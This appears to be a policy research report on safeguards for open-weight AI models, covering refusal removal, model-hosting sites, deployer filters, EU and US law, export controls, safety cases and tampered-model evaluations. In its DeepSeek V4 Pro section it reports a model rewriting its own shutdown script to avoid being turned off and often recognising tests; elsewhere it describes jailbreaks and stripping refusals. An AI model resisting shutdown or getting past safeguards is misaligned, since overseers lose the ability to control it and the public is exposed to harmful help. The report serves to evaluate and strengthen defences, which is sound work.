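Among the studies of weakened refusals, only Yu and colleagues let models search the live web, and their models were small. Nawal and colleagues used real web pages but selected them in advance. An and colleagues used a closed collection of Wikipedia articles, as did Indira Saravanan and Fraser. None of these studies establishes how often an ordinary web search returns a dangerous answer, and none covers the strongest models of late 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions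 would have broken the providers' terms of service, so providers would have to test those models themselves or give researchers permission.

A better experiment would use the same questions and instructions throughout, and compare a company's document store with saved results from live web searches. For each source, researchers would measure the rate of unsafe answers, U, with no documents, with documents on the topic and with documents containing the answer:

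```
effect of the topic    =  U(topic only) − U(no documents)
effect of the answer   =  U(answer included) − U(topic only)
```

Retrieved documents could affect an ordinary model's answers both by adding knowledge and by weakening its refusals. Researchers could separate these effects by repeating the test on a copy of the model with its refusals removed, where the documents could add knowledge but not weaken refusals. They should also give the same passages to people without a model. If those people did just as well, the model would be adding little to the danger, and the company should focus on its search tool instead.

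## Who can apply safeguards when a model is run locally

Someone who runs an open-weight model locally can remove its refusals, leave out its classifiers and give it any documents they like. Most people still depend on somebody else for part of this. They download the weights from a website, and if the model is too big for their computer, they rent a larger one or pay a company to run the model for them. Many people never handle the weights, because they use a product that another organisation has built on the model. Governments can make rules for all of these organisations, which differ in what they can see and stop:

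| Who | What they can see | What they can stop | What they can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site that distributes models | Files, descriptions, uploaders' accounts and download counts | New downloads from that site | Use of existing copies, or uploads to other sites |
| Inference provider, which runs the model for customers | Requests, answers and accounts | A single answer, or a customer's access | Customers moving to another provider or their own machine |
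| Company that rents out computers | Who pays, and how much computing they use | A customer's whole account | Harmful use that nobody has reported |
| Deployer | Everything that passes through its own application | Requests and answers in that application | Use of the same model anywhere else |
| State | What companies report and investigators find | Conduct by people and companies within its reach | Private use that it never discovers, and most activity abroad |

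### Websites that distribute models

Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, held more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Uploaders choose the tags, so the count leaves out altered models that aren't tagged. It also probably includes several copies of the same model, and it doesn't show how many people used the models.

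Hugging Face's rules don't clearly forbid models whose refusals have been removed. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a copy of the rules, lists content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. But somebody may remove a model's refusals for another purpose, such as writing violent fiction or testing the security of their own network.

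In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. The same person's other altered models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that people could download after accepting some conditions, and so did models that other uploaders advertised for offensive hacking. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and left the rest. If the advertising was the reason, an uploader could avoid removal by changing only the description.

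Taking down altered copies achieves less when the original has weak refusals. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of the original GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They also concluded that the model is good at building complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but in September the US government's testers also rated the model's hacking ability highly for an open-weight model.

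A site that distributes models is also harder to moderate than one that hosts pictures, because a moderator can look at a picture but has to run a model to find out what it does. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* similarly says that the risks of models need deeper analysis than those of static content. The site could automate some of this by sending each new model a standard set of harmful requests. It would then have to decide what to do with the many models that answer them, some of which never had any refusal training.

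Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering altered models to everyone is a further step. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, said the result is just a model that answers questions. Andrew Arditi, whose research on refusal helped lay the foundations for such tools, said he felt "a bit torn".

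Models made to imitate real people give some idea of what deletion can achieve. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai, another site for sharing models, changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 of them. About 5,000 of those turned up on Hugging Face, which is a large number of abusive models but at most a tenth of what Civitai deleted. Deletion may have made many of the others harder to find, though the figures don't cover copies on other sites or on private computers.

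Hugging Face has more control when it also runs the software. Its Spaces are tools that run in the cloud, so visitors don't have to download anything. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on the platform, and seven undressed a woman in a picture when plainly asked to. Only 3% of the tools it audited had any moderation, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests. On Spaces, the platform or the tool's developer could check each request and picture, as the provider of a hosted model can.

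### Companies that run models or rent out computers

The size of a model largely determines whether people can run it at home. The memory needed to hold the weights is:

```
memory in bytes  =  number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8
```

People often compress the weights to about 4 bits per parameter. A model with 4 billion parameters then needs 2 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. One with 70 billion needs 35 gigabytes, which requires an expensive desktop computer. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs 1,400 gigabytes, so nearly everyone who uses it has to rent computing power or use an inference provider.

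An inference provider receives the text of each request and produces the answer on its own machines, so it can run classifiers and monitor accounts even though it didn't build the model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* calls for more attention to cloud services, programming interfaces, identity systems and monitoring tools, because people reach AI systems through them.

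The provider also chooses which version of a model to run. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from using the internet, published the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Around a third of the answers gave help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. Two of the models were public versions that somebody had modified to remove refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

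The benchmark also suggests that an unaltered open-weight model can be about as safe as a closed one. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which has open weights, did best of the 27 models tested. A provider that serves a well-trained open-weight model unaltered may therefore give its customers reasonable protection even without a classifier. It still has good reason to add one that reads the whole answer, because in 15% of cases the models opened with a warning or refusal but then supplied the harmful content.

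These results probably understate the problem. The testers sent each request once, without jailbreaks or follow-up questions, and covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on their list.

Some inference providers don't want to apply safeguards. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, describes a company that sells access to open-weight models with their refusals permanently removed, for uses such as testing security and generating data. Customers need neither the skill to alter a model nor a computer that can run one. A government could regulate such a company if it operates openly within the country's borders, but other inference providers can do little about it.

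A company that only rents out computers sees much less than an inference provider. It knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but the customer installs the model and normally keeps the requests private. Hospitals and banks wouldn't rent a machine whose owner could read their records. The rental company can check customers' identities, forbid certain uses in its contract, and close an account after a complaint or a court order. It would struggle to act earlier because a computer running an altered model for a criminal looks much like one running the original for a bank.

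### Safeguards that a deployer can add

A deployer that runs a model on its own machines has to supply the checks that a hosted service might have provided. It may need them more, because deployers often compress small models to save memory, and compression can weaken refusals. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, built a system of checks for this situation. It uses existing kinds of safeguard and links four decisions:

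1. **Admission.** Fixed rules and a small classifier look for harmful requests and attempts to override the model's instructions. A rejected request goes no further.
2. **Routing.** The system compares the request with examples from the deployer to work out what the person wants. A message that suggests a risk of self-harm, for instance, can trigger special instructions to the model.
3. **Evidence.** The system searches the deployer's documents and gives the model the best passages if they match the request closely enough.
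4. **Release.** The system checks the answer for harmful content. It also generates several alternative answers to see whether they agree, and compares the answer with any passages it retrieved.

The system records each decision and the reason for it, so the deployer can later find out which check failed.

Zhou and colleagues put the system around a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and sent it 400 harmful requests. They then removed the checks on requests and answers in turn:

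| Checks in use | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.25% | 0.3 seconds |
| No check on requests | 6.75% | 4.0 seconds |
| No check on answers | 0.25% | 0.3 seconds |
| Neither check | 16.5% | 2.4 seconds |
| Model alone | 15.75% | 2.5 seconds |

The check on requests provided nearly all the protection in this test, and it saved time because the model didn't have to answer rejected requests. The check on answers made no difference while the check on requests was in place, but it also looks for invented facts, which the test didn't measure.

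The system was less impressive on a mixture of 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. It blocked 88% of the harmful requests and 10.5% of the harmless ones, while the model alone blocked 69% and 1.5%. At these rates, if a clinic's chatbot received 10,000 requests and 10 were harmful, the system would stop about two more harmful requests than the model alone and wrongly block about 900 more harmless ones. A clinic would probably want to loosen the rules for ordinary medical questions before using the system.

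Zhou and colleagues also found that good checks can fail if a deployer connects them badly. In one experiment, the system recorded that it had rejected a request but let the request continue, and the share of harmful requests it stopped fell from 81.5% to 54%. A company could make this mistake by logging warnings that nobody acts on. In another experiment, the researchers withheld the retrieved passages from the final check. The share of correct decisions about whether to release an answer fell from 96% to 69.5%, and the share of answers blocked rose from 5.5% to 34%.

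The full system made the right decision in 83% of a broader set of 600 test cases. It did worst, at 70%, when it had to judge whether an answer was acceptable, as with comparisons between social groups. It stopped 104 of 107 requests that the researchers had disguised or translated, but they wrote these themselves, and a determined attacker would have more time and could try many variations. The researchers used one main model. They also considered each request separately, so the results don't cover a plan spread over a long conversation.

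The deployer sets all the rules and thresholds in SAFESHIELD, which suits a school or hospital that wants to protect the people who use its chatbot. The system can also stop a pupil who wants harmful answers, as long as the pupil can't change the settings or copy the model. But whoever runs the machine can switch the checks off, however accurate they are.

### What European law requires of someone who modifies a model

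The EU AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the company that develops it and places it on the European market. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives the first two duties for free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

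Somebody who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold for this:

```
computing used for the modification  >  1/3 × computing used to train the original model
```

If the modifier doesn't know how much computing went into the original model, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ calculations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only the modification. A modifier who passes the threshold for a systemic-risk model also takes on the heavier duties.

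This threshold spares small companies from a developer's duties when they fine-tune a model on their own data, but it also misses nearly everyone who removes safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models, they used about 0.05% as many tokens as in pretraining. If computing is proportional to tokens, that is about 600 times below the threshold. Removing refusals usually takes even less computing. The amount of computing is therefore a poor guide to whether somebody has made a model more dangerous, although it is a reasonable guide to how different the new model might be.

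People who build on a model can have other duties under the Act. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never changes the weights. The Act also requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign people to oversee them, to monitor how they work and to keep logs. A regulator could use these logs to check whether a hospital's safeguards were switched on.

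The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from a deployer's duties. Someone who downloads an altered model and runs it at home for personal use therefore has no duty under the Act to install a filter. Criminal law still applies if they use the model's answers to commit a crime, but only after the safeguards have failed.

### Where American law places the duty

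American state laws on the most capable models also concentrate on the original developer. California's SB 53 applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Computing for fine-tuning counts towards the threshold only if the developer does it. Someone who downloads a finished model and removes its refusals would use far fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and a similar law in Illinois also place the duty on large developers.

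The federal position was less clear in late 2026. The Trump administration had adopted a framework for AI models without publishing it, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that people outside the administration didn't know which models it covered. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights.

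Bills in Congress would also put responsibility on developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Another bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Neither was law in early December 2026. Approval before release could work for open weights because the developer still has the only copies at that point. Liability is harder to apply because a court might have to decide whether the developer should pay for harm caused by a version that someone else had altered.

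A licensing system for weights could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any such system. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could carry out a ban on open weights.

### What export controls can reach

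A government can use export controls to stop companies from supplying a product to foreigners. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because a US export control order required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the United States had previously applied such controls to the chips that train AI models but never to a model. The order took effect quickly because Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled.

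Within days, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that let anyone download and use them. The American order couldn't affect a Chinese company's model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, 22 days after the release date it gives for the weights. The assessment rates GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Defenders can use such a report to decide what to prepare for, but it comes too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

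The order may still have delayed access to stronger abilities. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as about as good at hacking as a closed model from February 2026, which put it about four months behind. Foreign users who lost access to Anthropic's best models couldn't get an exact replacement by downloading GLM-5.2. The suspension also took the models away from people who were using them to find and fix software flaws.

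Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A government can act on access to hosted models, as the June order showed, and on manufacturing. Just Security reported in August 2026 that controls on equipment for making advanced chips still impose real costs and delays, although they can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

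Published weights have mostly been outside these controls. A US rule of January 2025 covered some closed model weights but excluded published ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion because it left most open development uncontrolled. The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Including open models would have required developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy. Just Security argues that this would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

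An export control can therefore keep a developer from publishing weights only if the government has power over that developer and acts in time.

### How much use passes through intermediaries

Intermediaries here are distribution sites, inference providers and companies that rent out computers. How much harm they can prevent depends first on how much harmful use passes through them. A rough estimate is:

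```
share of harmful use prevented  =  s · a · d · (1 − r)
```

Here s is the share of harmful use that passes through an intermediary at a time when the intermediary could act, and a is the share of that use handled by intermediaries that apply safeguards. Of the harmful use they handle, d is the share they stop, and r is the share of stopped users who then get the same help elsewhere.

Suppose 80% of harmful use passes through intermediaries, half of that goes through ones with safeguards, the safeguards stop 90% of it, and half of the stopped use happens elsewhere instead. Intermediaries then prevent 18% of all harmful use. If only 20% passes through intermediaries, they prevent 4.5%, even though their safeguards are just as good. These numbers are invented, and the real share that passes through intermediaries is probably very different for image abuse, fraud and terrorism.

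Download counts are a poor way to estimate s because one copy might serve thousands of people and another might never run. Inference providers could publish how many requests they handle for each open-weight model, but those counts would mostly reflect harmless use, and people planning a crime have more reason to use a private copy.

Investigations of actual crimes would be more informative. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI helped with a plot or attack, involving at least 11 tools. If investigators consistently recorded whether the person used a developer's own service, another company's server or a local copy, they could begin to estimate s for terrorism. The estimate would probably be too high, because hosted services keep records that police can request, while someone can delete a local model and its conversations.

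Researchers could estimate the other quantities more directly. They could pose as customers of many inference providers and record which ones block a standard set of harmful requests. To estimate r, they could count downloads of altered models across several sites before and after one site removes them. If total downloads barely changed, the removal would have moved people to other sites without reducing access. A lasting fall would suggest that removal works, though some people might instead have started sharing copies privately.

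## What has to be tested before a layer can be relied on

A test shows only that a safeguard works under the conditions of the test, so anyone who wants to rely on a layer has to decide exactly what they are claiming before choosing a test. Engineers in fields such as aviation and healthcare do this in a safety case, which consists of a claim, an argument and evidence.

A hospital, for example, might claim that its chatbot gives patients dangerous advice in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations. It might argue that the chatbot answers only from approved leaflets, that a classifier checks every answer, and that a nurse reviews anything the classifier flags. Its evidence could be tests of the search tool and the classifier, and records of how quickly nurses respond. If a later test shows that the classifier misses half of the dangerous answers, the hospital can see which step has failed and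 whether the others are enough to support the claim.

### How the claim changes with access

A safety case covers a specific use in a defined environment, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain. A company that hosts a model controls much of that environment. A company that publishes the weights controls none of it, so it has to make a much broader claim:

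| | "This service is safe" | "These weights are safe to publish" |
|---|---|---|
| Who the claim covers | People who use the service | Anyone who obtains a copy, including people who alter it |
| What the argument can use | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring, bans and withdrawal | What the model doesn't know, how hard it is to retrain, and what people can already get elsewhere |
| Main evidence | Tests of the whole service, and records of incidents | Tests of retrained copies, and comparisons with other available models |
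| What could overturn it | A new jailbreak or a faulty update | A better way to retrain the model, better tools or new data |
| What the company can do then | Repair or suspend the service | Warn people and publish a corrected version, while old copies remain in use |

McDermid and colleagues summarise four safety arguments other researchers have proposed for advanced AI. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause unacceptable harm, that controls prevent the harm, that the model reliably behaves well even though it could cause harm, or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe. Once the weights are public, users can leave out the controls and train away the good behaviour. The developer then has to rely mostly on the first argument, and show that the model still can't cause unacceptable harm after a serious attempt to retrain it. McDermid and colleagues doubt that anyone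 can make a strong argument of this kind without understanding how the model works internally.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues use "upstream safety" for work on a general model and "downstream safety" for work on a system in the setting where it is used. A developer working upstream might test whether a model can help with a biological weapon, whoever is asking. An engineer working downstream starts from a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate, and works back to its possible causes.

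The same machine can need different safeguards in different places. In a care home, a humanoid robot has to limit the force it uses on frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to disable the robot before they start work.

Engineers sometimes try to assess a component without knowing where it will be used. This is hard even for an electric motor, which has far fewer possible uses than a language model. A carmaker might put a motor on each wheel, or only at the rear, and McDermid and colleagues found that analysing all these possibilities was more complicated than analysing one actual design.

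One proposal is to link separate arguments about the general model, the model as adapted for a purpose, the system around it and the ethics of using it. Under this proposal, retrieval belongs in the argument about the adapted model. This seems right, because retrieved documents can weaken refusals, and a developer's tests without documents can't establish how the model will behave with a hospital's documents.

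This scheme works badly for deliberate misuse of published weights, because a criminal, unlike a hospital, has no reason to write the downstream part of the safety case. The developer's case therefore has to cover the criminal's use as well, although the developer knows nothing about it.

The two fields also expect very different levels of reliability. Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations, while upstream testers often report jailbreak success rates in the tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues point out that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the context of use, which developers' frameworks mostly leave out.

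Testing alone rarely establishes very low failure rates. If testers see no failures in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident that:

```
failure rate  <  about 3 / n
```

A thousand trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. The hospital would need about 300,000 clean conversations to support its claim from testing alone, which is one reason to have a nurse as well. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. That may hold for patients' questions, but attackers look for the requests most likely to succeed, so a clean result on a fixed list of harmful requests is much weaker evidence of how often attacks will succeed.

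### When two safeguards fail together

Developers often argue that a system is safe because a harmful request would have to get past several safeguards. The strength of this argument depends on how often the safeguards fail on the same requests. Suppose a service relies on a classifier and on refusal training, and each misses 10% of harmful requests:

```
share answered  =  share the classifier misses × share of those that the model also fails to refuse
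```

If the failures are independent, the model answers 10% of the 10% that the classifier misses, or 1% of the total. The share can be ten times as high without either safeguard getting worse:

| Situation | Model's failure rate on requests the classifier missed | Harmful requests answered, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10% | 100 |
| Some shared weaknesses | 50% | 500 |
| Exactly the same failures | 100% | 1,000 |
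| Local user removes both safeguards | Does not apply | 10,000 |

Engineers distinguish two ways safeguards can fail together. In a common mode failure, several parts fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. In a common cause failure, one event, such as a flood, disables several parts. McDermid and colleagues warn that two AI models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and they have the same concern about a developer adapting one model to serve as its own safeguard. If the classifier in the example were a fine-tuned copy of the main model, a disguise that fooled one might well fool the other. An AI adviser that vouches for a similar model would have this problem too.

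A developer can reduce the overlap in what its safeguards miss by using safeguards that work in different ways. Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier, for instance, tended to make different mistakes. But measuring the overlap requires harmful requests that one safeguard has already missed, and these are scarce. If the classifier misses 10% of harmful requests, testers need to run 1,000 to find about 100 that it misses.

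Variety doesn't help in the last row of the table, because one person's decision disables both safeguards. The figure of 10,000 assumes that the model can give correct answers, so a test of published weights has to measure what the model can do as well as what it refuses.

### Three tests of increasing severity

Testers can leave all the safeguards in place, switch off those in the hosting service, or also retrain the model. Each step brings the test closer to what a determined person with the weights could do:

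| Test | What testers do | What the result can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| System as served | Use the product with all its safeguards on | A claim about that service at the time of the test | A claim about the weights without the service |
| Safeguard-free test | Switch off the hosting service's safeguards but leave the weights unchanged | A claim about an unaltered copy used without filters | A claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability |
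| Tampered-model test | Retrain the model to remove refusals or raise dangerous abilities, then test it | An estimate of the worst case for attackers with similar skill and money | A guarantee against better attackers or later methods |

Testing the system as served is the most direct way to check what customers will experience. It can also find faults in the connections between safeguards, such as a warning that the software records and then ignores. But a good overall result can hide a weak layer. If a classifier blocks nearly every harmful request, testers learn little about whether the model would have refused.

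Testing a model without external safeguards shows how much of the protection comes from the model itself. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy would require such a test before the company published any weights. The test suits a school that plans to run an unaltered model without extra filters. But it leaves the model's refusals in place, so when the model refuses, testers can't tell whether it knows the answer.

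In a tampered-model test, testers modify the model to find out what an attacker could get it to do. *TamperBench* did this for refusals, while other studies also try to increase a model's dangerous abilities. If skilled testers with a large budget can't bring out an ability, most attackers probably can't either, but failure after a brief attempt is weak evidence. A high score doesn't prove that the model would help with a real attack, because an exam or an exercise leaves out many practical difficulties.

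A developer of a hosted model may still want to test a tampered model, since someone could steal the weights. If the retrained model can't help with a biological weapon, the developer also has good evidence that the service can't. A bad result doesn't prove that the service is unsafe, because its classifiers and monitoring might still prevent the harm.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

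Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) shows how much the choice of test can change a result. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment of its August model, and Concordia AI published it in late November. Concordia AI says the two companies agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek didn't review, revise or veto the findings.

The assessment consists of 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026): 16 of the model's abilities, 13 of its behaviour and 7 of its resistance to attack. Concordia AI compared the model with DeepSeek's April version and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT 5.6 Sol. It found V4 Pro's dangerous abilities to be below those of the strongest open-weight and closed models in all five risk areas:

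| Risk area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help people find and exploit flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests and may help with tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but less than the best models in the comparison |
| Harmful manipulation | Makes more obvious attempts at manipulation than the April version; avoids harmful persuasion more often than that version but less often than the other models |
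| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods |

The loss-of-control tests also produced the most widely reported result. Concordia AI gave the model a task in a setting that contained a script for shutting it down afterwards. The model rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

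Concordia AI doesn't say in its summary what these guardrails were. It calls them "additional guardrails" and contrasts the unguarded model with a "guarded API". Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, describes them as DeepSeek's own. The missing detail matters to a company that wants to run V4 Pro itself. The company could write similar guardrails if they were instructions in a system prompt, but if they were classifiers on DeepSeek's servers, it would have to find a substitute, which might not bring the rate down to 12%.

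The summary also leaves out the number of cases, as Faisal notes. If each condition had 25 cases, the model rewrote the script 10 times without guardrails and 3 times with them. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 20. If the rates were the same across several hundred cases, there would be little doubt that the guardrails helped.

Concordia AI also urges caution because the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. Faisal reports signs of this in 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the shutdown script as a puzzle to solve, so the real rate could be higher or lower than 40%. Faisal adds that the researchers warn against treating the behaviour as evidence of intent. The percentages also describe cases built to make finishing a task conflict with shutting down,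 which ordinary users would rarely do.

The risk of relying on the model's own refusals was clearer under jailbreaks. When attackers adapted their attempts to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that the American research group FAR.AI had already found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

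Concordia AI found these weaknesses through an API, without retraining the model. Its unguarded results therefore apply to people who use V4 Pro as released, but they don't cover a model with altered weights and probably understate what someone could do with one.

### Measuring the safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's safety gap as its effective dangerous ability with its safeguards removed, minus its effective dangerous ability with them in place. A model has a high effective dangerous ability if it both complies with dangerous requests and gives accurate help.

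Ideally, researchers would measure this with realistic dangerous requests and answers checked by experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one would itself be dangerous. They used an estimate instead:

```
E           =  accuracy × compliance
safety gap  =  E after removal − E before removal
```

Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, the exam that O'Brien and colleagues also used. Compliance is the share of open-ended dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

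In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed these scores. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while altered ones complied with up to 95%. Taking 5% and 95% as round figures for both models gives:

| | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
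|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| E before removal | 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.028 | 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.043 |
| E after removal | 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.523 | 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.808 |
| Safety gap | 0.495 | 0.765 |

With their safeguards intact, the two models look about equally safe. The larger one knows much more, so removing its refusals adds more risk. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both model families, although the original 70-billion-parameter Llama complied far more often than the other original Llama models. A developer that tested only safeguarded models could conclude that risk hardly increases with size.

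The estimate is crude because it combines answers to harmless exam questions with compliance on dangerous requests, and a model may be worse at the dangerous task than its exam score suggests. The exam also overstates weak models' ability, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. The 1-billion-parameter model scored only about nine points higher, so its true gap is probably much smaller than 0.495, and the gap may grow faster with model size than estimated.

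Altering a model can also damage it. After some kinds of retraining, models scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, although larger models lost less. Another method caused almost no damage. Testers therefore need to measure the quality of the altered model's answers as well as its compliance, or they may overstate the danger.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

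OpenAI ran a more demanding tampered-model test before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it and how much it would add to what people could already use (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

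OpenAI assumed an attacker with good technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is much stronger than one who only wants to remove refusals. OpenAI's threshold for concern was "High" capability, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

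The comparison included three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" in both areas, but it was already treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology, so the biology results needed particular care.

On one biology test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts, which shows why the researchers didn't rely on the released model. The retrained model still fell short of experts on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

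Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models but wouldn't substantially advance them. The retrained gpt-oss was also weaker than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either area, and the findings contributed to the decision to release it.

The researchers admit that they didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated the worst case for those models. This makes their conclusion about added risk more convincing, since gpt-oss had an advantage in the comparison and still came out only slightly ahead. It doesn't help establish whether gpt-oss was below "High", which depends on how well OpenAI retrained its own model and where it set the threshold.

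METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counted eight as implemented and another, to set out clear criteria for "High", as partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't reveal them. Outsiders can therefore examine much of the evidence but can't check the claim it was meant to support.

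METR's review had narrow limits. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 working days, and didn't ask METR whether to publish the weights. The review also excluded better-resourced organisations, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result. METR had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval and removed one reference to a confidential draft, though it says its conclusions didn't change.

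Concordia AI had more freedom to publish than METR, but METR saw details of the training and records of how a retrained model had behaved. An outside review would be more useful if it combined METR's access with Concordia AI's freedom to publish. Other researchers have proposed going further and having a team of critics write a "risk case" to counter the developer's safety case, so that a regulator can read both. McDermid and colleagues think this could have considerable merit.

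### How a conclusion from 2025 ages

One of the two conclusions the gpt-oss study supports, that gpt-oss added little to existing open-weight models, is now safer to rely on. Much stronger open-weight models have appeared since, including GLM-5.2, so someone looking for dangerous help would now have less reason to choose gpt-oss.

The conclusion that attackers couldn't raise gpt-oss to "High" has weakened. The weights haven't changed, but people may now have better training methods, better data and better software for turning a model into an agent. They can also use newer models to produce training examples. The 2025 test covered what OpenAI could do at the time, so it can't rule out what somebody could do with the same weights in 2026.

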